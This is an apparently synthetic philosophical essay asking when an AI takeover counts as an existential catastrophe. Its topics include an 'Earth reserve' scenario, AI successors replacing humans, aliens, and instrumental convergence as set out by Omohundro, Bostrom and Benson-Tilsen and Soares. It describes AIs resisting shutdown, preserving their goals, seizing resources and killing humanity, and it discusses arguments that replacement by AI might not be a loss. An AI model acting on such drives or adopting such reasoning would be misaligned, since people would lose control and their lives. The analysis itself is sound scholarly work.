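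For someone who counts only people now alive, the unit is the value of the rest of those people's lives. Killing them all would destroy this value, so extinction with expansion is still an existential catastrophe. But settling other galaxies would take far longer than a human lifetime, so people alive today would die long before most of the benefits arrived. If medicine kept them alive for thousands of years, they might benefit from settlement. Suppose settlement would double the value of their lives and had a 20 percent chance of happening. The reserve would then reduce the value they could expect by 17 percent, which is well below either threshold.

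### Does losing a possible future harm anyone?

The large loss in the first row of the table comes from an ethical view called totalism. As Greaves describes it, the goodness of an outcome, as far as welfare is concerned, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Preventing a happy life from beginning lowers this sum as much as losing an equally happy one. A totalist can therefore call the Earth reserve terrible without saying that it is terrible for anybody.

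Many people find this hard to accept because they hold some version of a person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. If so, the reserve does not harm the trillions of settlers who would otherwise have existed, because they never exist.

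The philosopher Johann Frick suggests why this might be right. He compares creating people to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, if we create people, we have a reason to make sure their lives go well, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to create people just because their lives would go well. On this view, filling the galaxies with happy people is like making a vast number of promises and keeping them all, and an AI that prevents this doesn't cause any promise to be broken.

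People alive at the time of the takeover might still count as victims, since they may have hoped for a future in space. An engineer might have spent a career designing starships, and a parent might have cared about what distant descendants would achieve. They have lost something, much as the owner of a stolen lottery ticket loses something even if the ticket would not have won. But most of the benefits of that future would have gone to other people, and it is hard to believe that disappointment about losing it would outweigh most of the value of a long and comfortable life.

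People born later in the reserve would grow up confined to one planet, but if their lives are good, the AI hasn't made them worse off than they would have been. A takeover would change which people are born, as even small acts do, and before long everyone born would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. This is an instance of what Parfit called the non-identity problem.

To apply the same reasoning on Earth, suppose the present generation uses up the world's resources, so that people two centuries from now live much poorer lives than the different people who would otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view implies that nobody is worse off, as long as those lives are still worth living, but most people think the present generation would have done something wrong. Perhaps we should compare how well people fare in each outcome even when they are different people. This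 would condemn using up the world's resources, but not necessarily the Earth reserve, whose inhabitants might live just as well as the settlers would have. The reserve would have fewer people, and a person-affecting view can still be neutral about that.

The last possible victim is humanity as a whole. Ord's comparison with parents who don't educate their child suggests this, but an uneducated child becomes an adult who has missed out, while humanity has no experiences or welfare beyond those of its members. We could instead value humanity's survival or achievements for their own sake. Greaves points out that philosophers have appealed to such values, rather than to welfare, to argue that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Frick himself has argued that humanity's survival is valuable in itself. But humanity survives in the Earth reserve, so someone who values its survival may have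 little objection to the reserve, while someone who cares about what humanity could achieve may object more strongly.

None of this shows that totalism is true, but a person doesn't have to be a strict totalist to conclude that the Earth reserve is an existential catastrophe. Even if each future life beyond Earth counted for only a thousandth as much as a life on Earth, a settled cosmos would be worth about 1,000 units in the example, and the reserve would destroy more than 99 percent of the expected value. The reserve is therefore an existential catastrophe for anyone who gives future people's existence some real weight and thinks humanity had more than a tiny chance of settling much of the cosmos. For someone who gives their existence no weight, it is one only if the loss of control is catastrophic in itself.

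### Is disempowerment enough?

People in the reserve can't decide what happens beyond Earth, and they can't remove the AI that does. Many accounts of AI risk treat this disempowerment as sufficient for an existential catastrophe. That claim is the last of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), one of the most detailed arguments that misaligned AI is dangerous. The first five are that (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that can plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use; (4) some systems will seek power and do great damage; and (5) this will eventually disempower nearly all of humanity for good.

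Carlsmith initially put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022. The probabilities of the premises multiply, so a reader who thinks the last premise is half as likely as Carlsmith does, and agrees about everything else, should halve the total. Yet Carlsmith discusses that premise only briefly, and Hadshar's review concentrates on the evidence for earlier steps.

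Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilization could realistically develop. The word "realistically" is important in the Earth reserve scenario, because the AI could always decide to hand over the galaxies. Carlsmith notes that he could jump out of a window in the same sense, although he isn't going to.

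The main reason to accept the premise is that rejecting it requires optimism about what the AI would do with its power. Some people expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to arrive at similar goals, but Carlsmith thinks the supposed rightness of those goals is a bad reason to expect this. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but doubts that people should rely on this when the AI is much more powerful than they are. The AI might also be conscious and enjoy its existence, or partly share human values. None of these hopes applies to the Earth reserve scenario, because everything the AI builds there is worthless by definition.

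His most important caveat is that the premise concerns unintentional disempowerment. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build. Some of those systems might matter morally and have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them may eventually be right. But he wants humanity to choose this deliberately, understanding what is at stake, rather than have AI force it on people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic of Kulveit et al. makes the related point that letting aligned AI make decisions could be very good, since humans can be selfish, close-minded and incompetent.

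Carlsmith's reasons therefore mostly concern what humanity might lose through disempowerment, including the chance to choose its future wisely. They support the premise if a great deal of value depends on that choice. They are less persuasive if humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth and lived much as it does in the reserve. Someone who expects that needs a reason to think that losing control is catastrophic even if it makes little difference to how well people live.

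To see what such a reason might be, we need to know what the inhabitants lose. Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means an AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food or form social connections. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each would be and whether some might be desirable, noting only that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a loss of democratic control.

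The Earth reserve involves little or no incapacitation, as long as "comfortably" means that people can still find meaning and company as well as food. But its inhabitants are disenfranchised. Although they might run their own schools and cities, an AI decides what happens everywhere else and whether the arrangement continues. Humanity would also lose its influence over those decisions if it went extinct.

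Whether the inhabitants are also dominated is more complicated. Power over others isn't always illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. The inhabitants of the reserve never consented, and the AI doesn't have to consider their interests. Some philosophers hold that merely being able to control people in this way is domination, so the AI dominates the inhabitants even though it leaves them alone. Bales concentrates on active domination, in which the AI exercises its power. The reserve probably involves some of that too, because the AI would have to stop anyone who tried to settle another planet.

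In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) cite Bales when they explain why an AI takeover would be an ethical catastrophe. They list humanity's loss of control over its future alongside extinction and the loss of the capacity to flourish. But Bales's categories only describe what people might lose, so they don't show that all these losses are similarly important.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) argues that even domination might not be so bad if the AI is friendly. He is answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that a friendly superintelligence would treat people like pets and make them less free, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it liked. Sparrow's objection applies even if the AI never turns cruel, just as an enslaved person is not free even if the owner will always be kind. If Sparrow is right, making the reserve permanent and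 comfortable doesn't restore its inhabitants' freedom.

In Luck's view, a benevolent superintelligence could dominate people "rightly" by allowing them as much freedom as they need but no more, much as some believers think God does. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reject this in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*. They consider such domination highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. Luck's argument would apply only to a friendlier version of the Earth reserve. An AI that wants only digits of pi might leave people comfortable, but it wouldn't do so, or limit their freedom, for their own good.

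In the earlier example, someone who gives space settlement no chance might value a future on Earth in which people govern themselves at 1 unit. People in the reserve are just as comfortable, so they lose only control. If the threshold is 50 percent, the reserve counts as an existential catastrophe only if life there is worth less than 0.5 units, which means control must be worth more than everything else in people's lives combined. If the threshold is 90 percent, life in the reserve must be worth less than 0.1 units, which means control must be worth more than nine times as much as everything else.

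This is difficult to believe about individual lives. Most people in history had almost no say in how their civilization developed, and we don't usually think that made their lives worth less than half as much. The comparison isn't perfect, because some humans were in charge and others could hope to overthrow them, whereas nobody in the reserve will ever be able to overthrow those in charge. Greaves also allows that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe, and humanity's self-government might be such a value. But anyone who relies on this has to explain why self-government outweighs the love, friendship, art and discovery that would continue on Earth. Without such an explanation, the Earth reserve is an existential catastrophe because of the loss of the cosmos, though disempowerment is still a serious wrong to the inhabitants.

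## Does AI expansion count if it fills space with valuable lives?

In the good successors case, the AI expands just as far as in the Earth reserve case, but it fills the galaxies with good lives instead of worthless things. So expansion alone can't explain why the Earth reserve is so bad. On any definition based on lost value, whether the expansion counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI does with the resources.

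### Replacement without loss

Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction would probably be a greater loss of value than the extinction of any other species on Earth. Humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and only humans are intelligent enough to have a realistic prospect of settling space. An AI, a genetically enhanced descendant of ours or a mutated form of a competing species could also have both features. Greaves therefore thinks that such beings could replace us without a catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view, if they were intelligent and sentient too.

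A capacity for well-being doesn't guarantee a good life. In a footnote, Greaves says the more basic requirement is that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. Even an AI without experiences could meet that requirement by creating other beings who flourish.

In the invented Earth reserve example, humanity had a 20 percent chance of settling a cosmos worth 1,000,000 units, so the expected value of the future before the takeover was about 200,000 units. If the successors live as well as human settlers would have, the takeover raises that value to 1,000,000. Killing everyone on Earth in the process would subtract only a unit or so, and by Greaves's inequality the takeover still wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. The gain is so large that the takeover would count as an existential eucatastrophe.

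Many people will find it monstrous to use that word for the murder of eight billion people. The inequality only compares how much value different futures contain, and most of us think murder is wrong for reasons this comparison leaves out. An AI could therefore commit the worst crime in history without destroying most of the future's value. Someone who wants "existential catastrophe" to cover this crime could count losses other than welfare, as Greaves allows, but would then have to say the loss of our species outweighs galaxies full of good lives.

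Ord's definition leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. He counts new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity" because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He thinks that if humans fail, the capacity to work out what is best and push the world toward it will disappear, so successors with that capacity would carry on humanity's potential. It is less clear what Ord should say about a cosmos full of contented animals tended by an AI that never thinks about right and wrong, because their lives might be good but nobody would be able to ask whether something better was possible.

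### How humans disappear

Some philosophers think the most important fact about the good successors case is whether the AI killed people or people gradually stopped having children. Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterward is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

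Torres, who holds a version of the equivalence view, can appeal to a case where everyone freely decides not to have children and the last generation lives comfortably. It is hard to name anyone harmed in that case, so good successors would add something good without having any harm to make up for. If the AI killed people instead, the successors' happiness would do nothing to make up for the killing. Someone who counts only people now alive would also call the killing an existential catastrophe, but not the voluntary decline.

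The usual reply comes from further-loss views. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness it would prevent. But good successors would supply that happiness, so a further-loss theorist who regrets their taking our place has to value something they don't supply. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that valuing things partly consists in wanting them to last, and his examples include singing, family celebrations and jokes. Successors might continue these traditions or have no interest in them. If they dropped them all, something would be lost, but only someone who thinks that strange new kinds of art and friendship are worth very little would count that loss as most of the future's value.

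Pro-extinctionists would also disagree among themselves. Some want humans gone for the sake of other species, and they might welcome AI successors that left nature alone. Others think existence itself does more harm than good, and they would see a cosmos full of new lives as a disaster, however happy those lives seemed to others.

Torres warns that broad definitions of "human" can hide these disagreements. If the word includes AI descendants, an AI could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Two people could both say they want to prevent human extinction, even though one hopes machines will replace our species.

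### Would actual successors be good?

Some prominent figures in AI sound relaxed about AIs replacing humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give examples in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. Sutton points out that humans succeeded earlier species and calls it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. They also cite a *New York Times* report that the Google co-founder Larry Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting.

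Sutton and Page are right that membership of our species is a poor test of whether a life matters, but so is winning a competition for resources. A weed can take over a garden without being the best thing that could grow there. Humans succeeded earlier animals and are capable of joy, but this doesn't show that whatever succeeds humans will be capable of it too.

Matthew Barnett makes a more careful argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026). An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the cosmos, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilization and expand. Barnett calls the AI case a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not prevent the 10²³ or more future lives that Bostrom once estimated the cosmos could support. He concludes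 that we should weigh the risk to people alive today against the lives that AI could save by speeding up medicine.

This conclusion holds only if the AI civilization is worth almost exactly as much as the human one. If it were worth 1 percent less, the difference would equal 10²¹ lives, more than 100 billion times the present population. Barnett answers that delaying AI would help the far future only if it permanently improved the outcome, and he doubts that anyone can predict such effects. That may be a good reason not to delay AI, but a takeover could still be an existential catastrophe, because it could destroy most of the future's value even if no policy would have prevented it.

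In an earlier post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett wrote that AI successors would be "capable of creating vast amounts of moral value". But they might use their abilities for something else. In response, Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people expect little value from such AIs because they picture a stereotype, an AI that wants only to make paperclips. His evidence for the stereotype's influence is a Twitter poll, which shows at most where some people's opinions come from. The paperclip example could still be misleading, because AIs that learn from human writing and work in a human economy might not have such strange goals.

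Barnett is responding partly to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be a good successor. Christiano noticed that many people are inclined to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate. We can imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its own version of profit as easily as we can imagine AIs doing so and making their own kind of art.

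Christiano also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and whether it wants things that would be good if it got them. If an AI can suffer or flourish, we shouldn't mistreat it, but the long-run future depends mainly on what it wants. An AI could deserve our compassion and still turn the galaxies into something worthless, just as a person we should treat kindly might make a terrible world ruler. Christiano worries that developers will learn to make AIs that seem sympathetic, and that people will then hand over the universe to AIs that want the wrong things.

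Christiano does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose we simulated the evolution of life on another planet until a civilization appeared, and then gave it control of our world. Its members would have their own values, but they would have evolved much as we did, so it is hard to see why their future would be worthless if ours isn't. He doubts, for example, that it would matter if the simulated planets were 10 percent smaller than real ones. He admits that nobody could build an AI this way in practice, so the example shows only that good successors are possible. Even if we could, he would prefer an aligned AI, because people could then take their time and still hand over control later.

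Christiano considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90. Giving it control would therefore lose at most 10 percent of the value an aligned AI would have achieved, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. But most unaligned AIs might not pass this test. Christiano's very uncertain guess was that, on average, their flourishing would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them. If the future would otherwise have been worth 100, the loss is 75 percent, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. He added that more thought could change his figure to 0 percent or to more than 90 percent,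 so the loss could meet both thresholds or neither.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Losing the Future*, another entry in the supplement to their book, they argue that a feature of minds will exist in the distant future mainly if something wants it to. Happiness could also arise as a by-product if it were the most efficient way to get work done. They doubt it would be, because the chess computer Deep Blue played very well without pleasure or pain, and feeling them wouldn't have improved its play. An AI that doesn't value consciousness would have no reason to give it to the machines it builds, and might remove its own.

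They present this as a guess and say they don't know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence cares about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. These odds leave more room for good successors than their bleak descriptions suggest. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the AI wants happy beings to exist, and that if it does, it creates a future worth 80 units, when we would otherwise have expected 100. If the future is worthless in every other case, its expected value is 24 units, a loss of 76 percent. That loss passes the lower threshold, but it would pass the higher one only if the chance were below 12.5 percent.

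The figure of 80 units is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure, this would be a tragedy compared with a future of people who care about one another and lead varied lives. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might call the same future nearly perfect. The two sides could agree on what the AI would build and still disagree about whether it had caused an existential catastrophe.

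They answer the charge of favoring humans by saying that their values are cosmopolitan. They would welcome strange minds, even ones with values very unlike ours, but they expect that most possible minds would not welcome others. A mind that doesn't care about variety would use everything within reach for its own purposes and leave no room for anyone else. This is a good answer to Page, whose open competition might have a single permanent winner. It is weaker against Barnett because it assumes that actual AIs will resemble a random selection from all possible minds. A critic who replied to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gave a reason to expect less value from AIs, one that doesn't depend on this assumption. The critic doubts that economic activity will produce most future beings, and expects people who reflect a great deal to become more altruistic. If so, humans might create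 good lives on purpose, while AIs that never came to care about welfare would create them only by accident.

### When nobody can tell

So far, we have stipulated whether the successors' lives are good or bad. In practice, people might have to judge a takeover without knowing whether the successors feel anything, and the successors' behavior may not settle the question. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes AIs that have conscious experiences but never feel good or bad, and others that pursue sophisticated plans with no experiences at all. He also argues that consciousness might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to deserve moral consideration. If he is right, we could have a complete theory of consciousness and still not know which successors matter.

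We can't simply trust what AIs say about their own well-being. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes how Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, works with Anthropic to interview its model Claude about its preferences and well-being. Developers train such models to answer as a helpful assistant would, so the answers may reflect that training rather than any inner life. Robert Long, who runs Eleos, agrees that we should be skeptical of these reports but thinks they are still worth collecting.

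Greaves's inequality can handle this uncertainty because it uses probabilities based on the available evidence. Suppose a cosmos full of good lives is worth 100 units and a cosmos without experiences is worth 0. If humanity was certain to reach the good outcome, the successors need at least a 50 percent chance of living well for the takeover not to be an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold, and at least a 10 percent chance at the 90 percent threshold. The required chances fall as humanity's own prospects worsen, so if humanity had only a 20 percent chance of reaching the good outcome, they would be 10 percent and 2 percent.

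This calculation ignores the possibility that the successors suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behavior, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel it if this made them more efficient. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the successors' lives are good, a 20 percent chance that they are bad to the same degree, and a 30 percent chance that the successors feel nothing. The expected value is then 50 − 20 = 30 units instead of 50. If suffering were as likely as happiness, the expected value would be 0, the same as that of an empty universe.

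If the definition uses objective chances, people's beliefs about the successors wouldn't affect whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. A takeover that looked terrible on the evidence wouldn't have been one if the successors in fact live well. If they feel nothing, the catastrophe happened when they took over, even if everyone was delighted at the time.

### Other civilizations

Aliens might also be able to use the cosmos. Greaves's measure leaves out any whom humans never meet, but an expanding AI might meet them. If it destroyed them, the world would lose value that human extinction alone would have left intact. An AI could therefore cause a larger loss than immediate, painless human extinction, which is the benchmark in Greaves's inequality.

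In a parable by Soares, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in their reply to the charge of favoring humans, an AI kills everyone on Earth, then spreads at close to the speed of light and tears apart other stars, including those of young alien civilizations. Older civilizations would be harder to destroy. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares expects advanced civilizations that meet in space to have reached the same technological limits, so trade would suit them better than a long war. This should also apply to an AI, so its likely victims would be civilizations too young to defend themselves and those that would have arisen later in places it had already taken.

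An expanding AI would also occupy space that aliens might otherwise have settled. Lukas Finnveden estimates that by the time we arrived, aliens would already hold about 95 percent of the space we could reach. If we never came, they would eventually reach about 70 percent of the remaining 5 percent, and the rest would stay empty. His estimate relies on a controversial rule under which our own existence is evidence that civilizations are common.

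Let human use of that remaining space be worth 100 units, and suppose that an AI would put it to worthless use. How much worse the AI is than plain extinction depends on how good the aliens' use of the space would be:

| | Aliens use space as well as humans | Half as well | Worthlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if humans go extinct and no AI expands | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Loss from extinction without expansion | 30 | 65 | 100 |
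| Loss from extinction with expansion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second loss compared with the first | 3.3 times | 1.5 times | The same |

If the AI also destroyed a young civilization worth 40 units, which humans would have left alone, the total loss would rise to 140 units. In the first column, that is almost five times the loss from extinction alone.

Which column applies depends on what aliens are like, and nobody has observed one. Soares expects a typical alien species to do much better than a misaligned AI built by humans, because its values would have evolved through a process more like the one that shaped ours. He also finds it plausible that aliens would do drastically worse than humans, which favors the middle column or something closer to the right-hand one. Aliens could build misaligned AIs of their own. Some might be cruel, in which case an AI that kept them out of a galaxy would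 prevent some harm. If there are no aliens within reach, the two kinds of extinction cause the same loss, except that a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth if the AI left the planet alone.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché concludes that preventing extinction matters less than people who care about the far future usually assume, if other civilizations would claim most of the resources anyway and use them about as well as humans would. Making sure that anything humans do send into space has good values then matters more. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, he argues for giving more weight to stopping a misaligned AI from becoming space-faring. Both conclusions depend on guesses about how common and how decent aliens are. A more robust claim is that, unless aliens would make things worse, an AI that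 kills everyone and expands is at least as bad as one that kills everyone and stops.

Extinction without expansion is still an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, because it is almost the same event as her benchmark. It destroys all the value that depended on humanity's survival, and unless the deaths are painless, it also adds suffering. This holds in every column of the table, even the first, where aliens make up for 70 percent of the loss. It also holds if another intelligent species later evolves on Earth, since Bostrom writes that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Someone who cares about all intelligent life could therefore agree that human extinction is an existential catastrophe and still think the universe would mostly recover from it.

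Aliens also change how the Earth reserve compares with extinction. If no one else could use the cosmos, the reserve is very slightly better than extinction, because people on Earth go on living well. If aliens would have used most of the space as well as humans would, the reserve is much worse than an extinction after which the AI stops. Although no humans die in the reserve, it destroys more than three times as much value on the figures in the first column.

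## Why would AIs with different final goals all seek resources?

An AI that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people and an AI that wanted to fill them with pi calculators would both need galaxies, though they would have almost nothing else in common. This shared need for resources is the main reason to predict that AIs with almost any final goal would expand across the cosmos. If the prediction is right, we could learn little about an AI's values just by watching it expand, because the good-successor and Earth-reserve scenarios might begin in much the same way.

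### Omohundro's drives

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out to show that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will exist unless someone deliberately counteracts them. A companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

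*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the first paper, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody gave it a wish to live or to own things.

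Omohundro reaches these conclusions by considering self-improvement. A better way to learn would improve all the robot's future games, so it has a strong reason to rewrite its own software. But a careless change to its goals could ruin those games, so it first needs to work out exactly what its goals are. Omohundro expects it to record them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and then to choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Agents that choose in other ways can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel in circles forever. An AI that can examine its own design could search for all such weaknesses and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

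Bostrom describes Omohundro's work as pioneering but departs from it in places. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a mind feels and sometimes resists. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other plans, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also sees no general reason for agents to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies would gain little by fixing them, and might save effort by leaving them alone. Bostrom's prediction is also narrower, covering a wide range of goals and situations rather than almost every sufficiently powerful AI.

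### Five instrumental goals

Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis starts from the claim that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. This inference requires that agents notice what would help them, which Bostrom thinks superintelligences would be especially good at, and that nothing else they value stops them from pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these things are useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them, because agents usually have more than one goal.

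The thesis predicts what kinds of things an AI would seek, not the steps it would take to get them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to chess, where someone watching a much stronger player can't predict the next move but can be fairly sure who will win.

Bostrom discusses five categories of instrumental goal and allows for exceptions to each:

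| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working toward its final goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent whose goals change may stop working toward its present ones | A new goal would make others trust it, or part of the old one costs too much to store |
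| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | The technology is useless to it, or could help rebels |
| Resources | Almost every project needs matter and energy | They cost more than they are worth, or rivals already hold them |

His example of an animal that gives up intelligence is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs much.

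An AI's goals can be preserved even if one copy of the AI is destroyed. An AI that had copied itself onto many machines might accept losing one of them, as long as the others kept working toward its goal. Bostrom therefore considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. An AI spread over many galaxies could lose much of its machinery and still pursue its goals, but it would have a strong reason to make sure that all the machinery shared them.

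Some of an AI's reasons to change its goals depend on other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an AI that adopts the goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the AI too, and lets others see the change so that they leave it alone. A singleton would have no rivals to deter or impress, so it would have fewer reasons to change its goals than an AI among equals.

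### Why more resources would help almost any goal

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would have reason to keep gathering resources after it had enough computers to run its mind, even if it had no rivals. He notes that when people gather far more than they need, they do so largely for social reasons, such as status and influence, which might not apply to such an AI. But the value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them. An AI with mature technology could turn the matter and energy of a second sun into faster computers, backup copies, defenses or living beings, while people have no use for one because we can't turn it into anything we want.

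Arbital tests the claim on four goals. Paperclips and diamonds both take matter and energy to make. A superintelligence that wanted a flourishing civilization could use more of both to make the civilization larger and longer-lasting. The hardest case is an AI that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. It could build a fortress around the button and store energy to maintain it, but no fortress is perfectly safe, so another star would always make the button slightly safer. In general, an AI will have a use for every joule of energy within reach if, for every plan π, there is another plan π′ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

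E[U given π′] > E[U given π]

The improvement can be tiny. Suppose the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and each star the AI uses cuts that chance to a tenth. The tenth star then reduces the chance of failure by less than one in a trillion. The AI has no other interests, and so no better use for the star, so it takes the star as long as getting it doesn't put the button at greater risk.

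Showing that resources would help an AI reach its goal doesn't prove that it would seek them, because something else might help more. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. A better alternative to acquiring resources would have to achieve more without acquiring any. If the stars within reach contain enough material for 10⁵⁵ paperclips, a paperclip-making AI that stayed at home would need a way to make more than 10⁵⁵ there, which seems hopeless. The same reasoning wouldn't support a narrower prediction, such as that the AI would mine metal with pickaxes, because there are probably better methods.

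Resources could still take more effort to get than they are worth. Bostrom expects that effort to fall steeply as technology improves, because an AI could build and launch just one self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Even resources of marginal value would then be worth collecting. An AI that cared only about its home planet would also have reasons to expand, since it could use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defenses around it.

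If an AI finds its first probe launch worthwhile, impatience alone would never make it stop launching them. Suppose a probe takes 1 unit of resources and eventually brings back 1,000, but the AI values a gain less the longer it has to wait, so the 1,000 units are worth only 500 to it at launch. That is still well worth the 1 unit. A launch 100 million years from now matters very little to the AI today, but it discounts the resources used and the resources gained by the same extra factor, so the ratio is still 500 to 1. Great impatience could, however, prevent the first launch. If the AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year and the 1,000 units take 1,000 years to arrive, they are worth only about 0.04 units at launch, much less than the 1 unit the probe takes.

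Not every possible goal would lead an AI to seek resources. Arbital presents convergence as a default, which developers could avoid by building an AI with a limited task and a penalty for side effects. An agent can also value something too much to use it as a resource. Someone who loves a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most other goals. How much they have to love the tree to spare it depends on what they could do with the wood.

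### A model of regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made this kind of trade-off precise. They asked when an agent would interfere with a region it didn't care about, such as the one where humans live. They mention the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

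Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, such as Earth or a distant galaxy. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions as it likes. Whatever it doesn't assign stays in the pool. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use resources up, produce new ones, or both. A resource can be matter or energy, but it can also be a technology or whatever the agent needs before it can travel to a region.

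After a finite number of steps the agent stops, and only the final state of the universe matters to it. If there are n regions and region i ends in state sᵢ, the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever possible strategy gives the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region h if every state of h has the same value for it. Because regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources, an indifferent agent's only possible reason to act in h is to get resources it can use elsewhere.

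### Cheap lunches and three theorems

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least the resources it used, and at least one action also produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later return more. Each action has to return what it used within a single time step, so a step must be long enough for the panels to generate as much energy as they took to make. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

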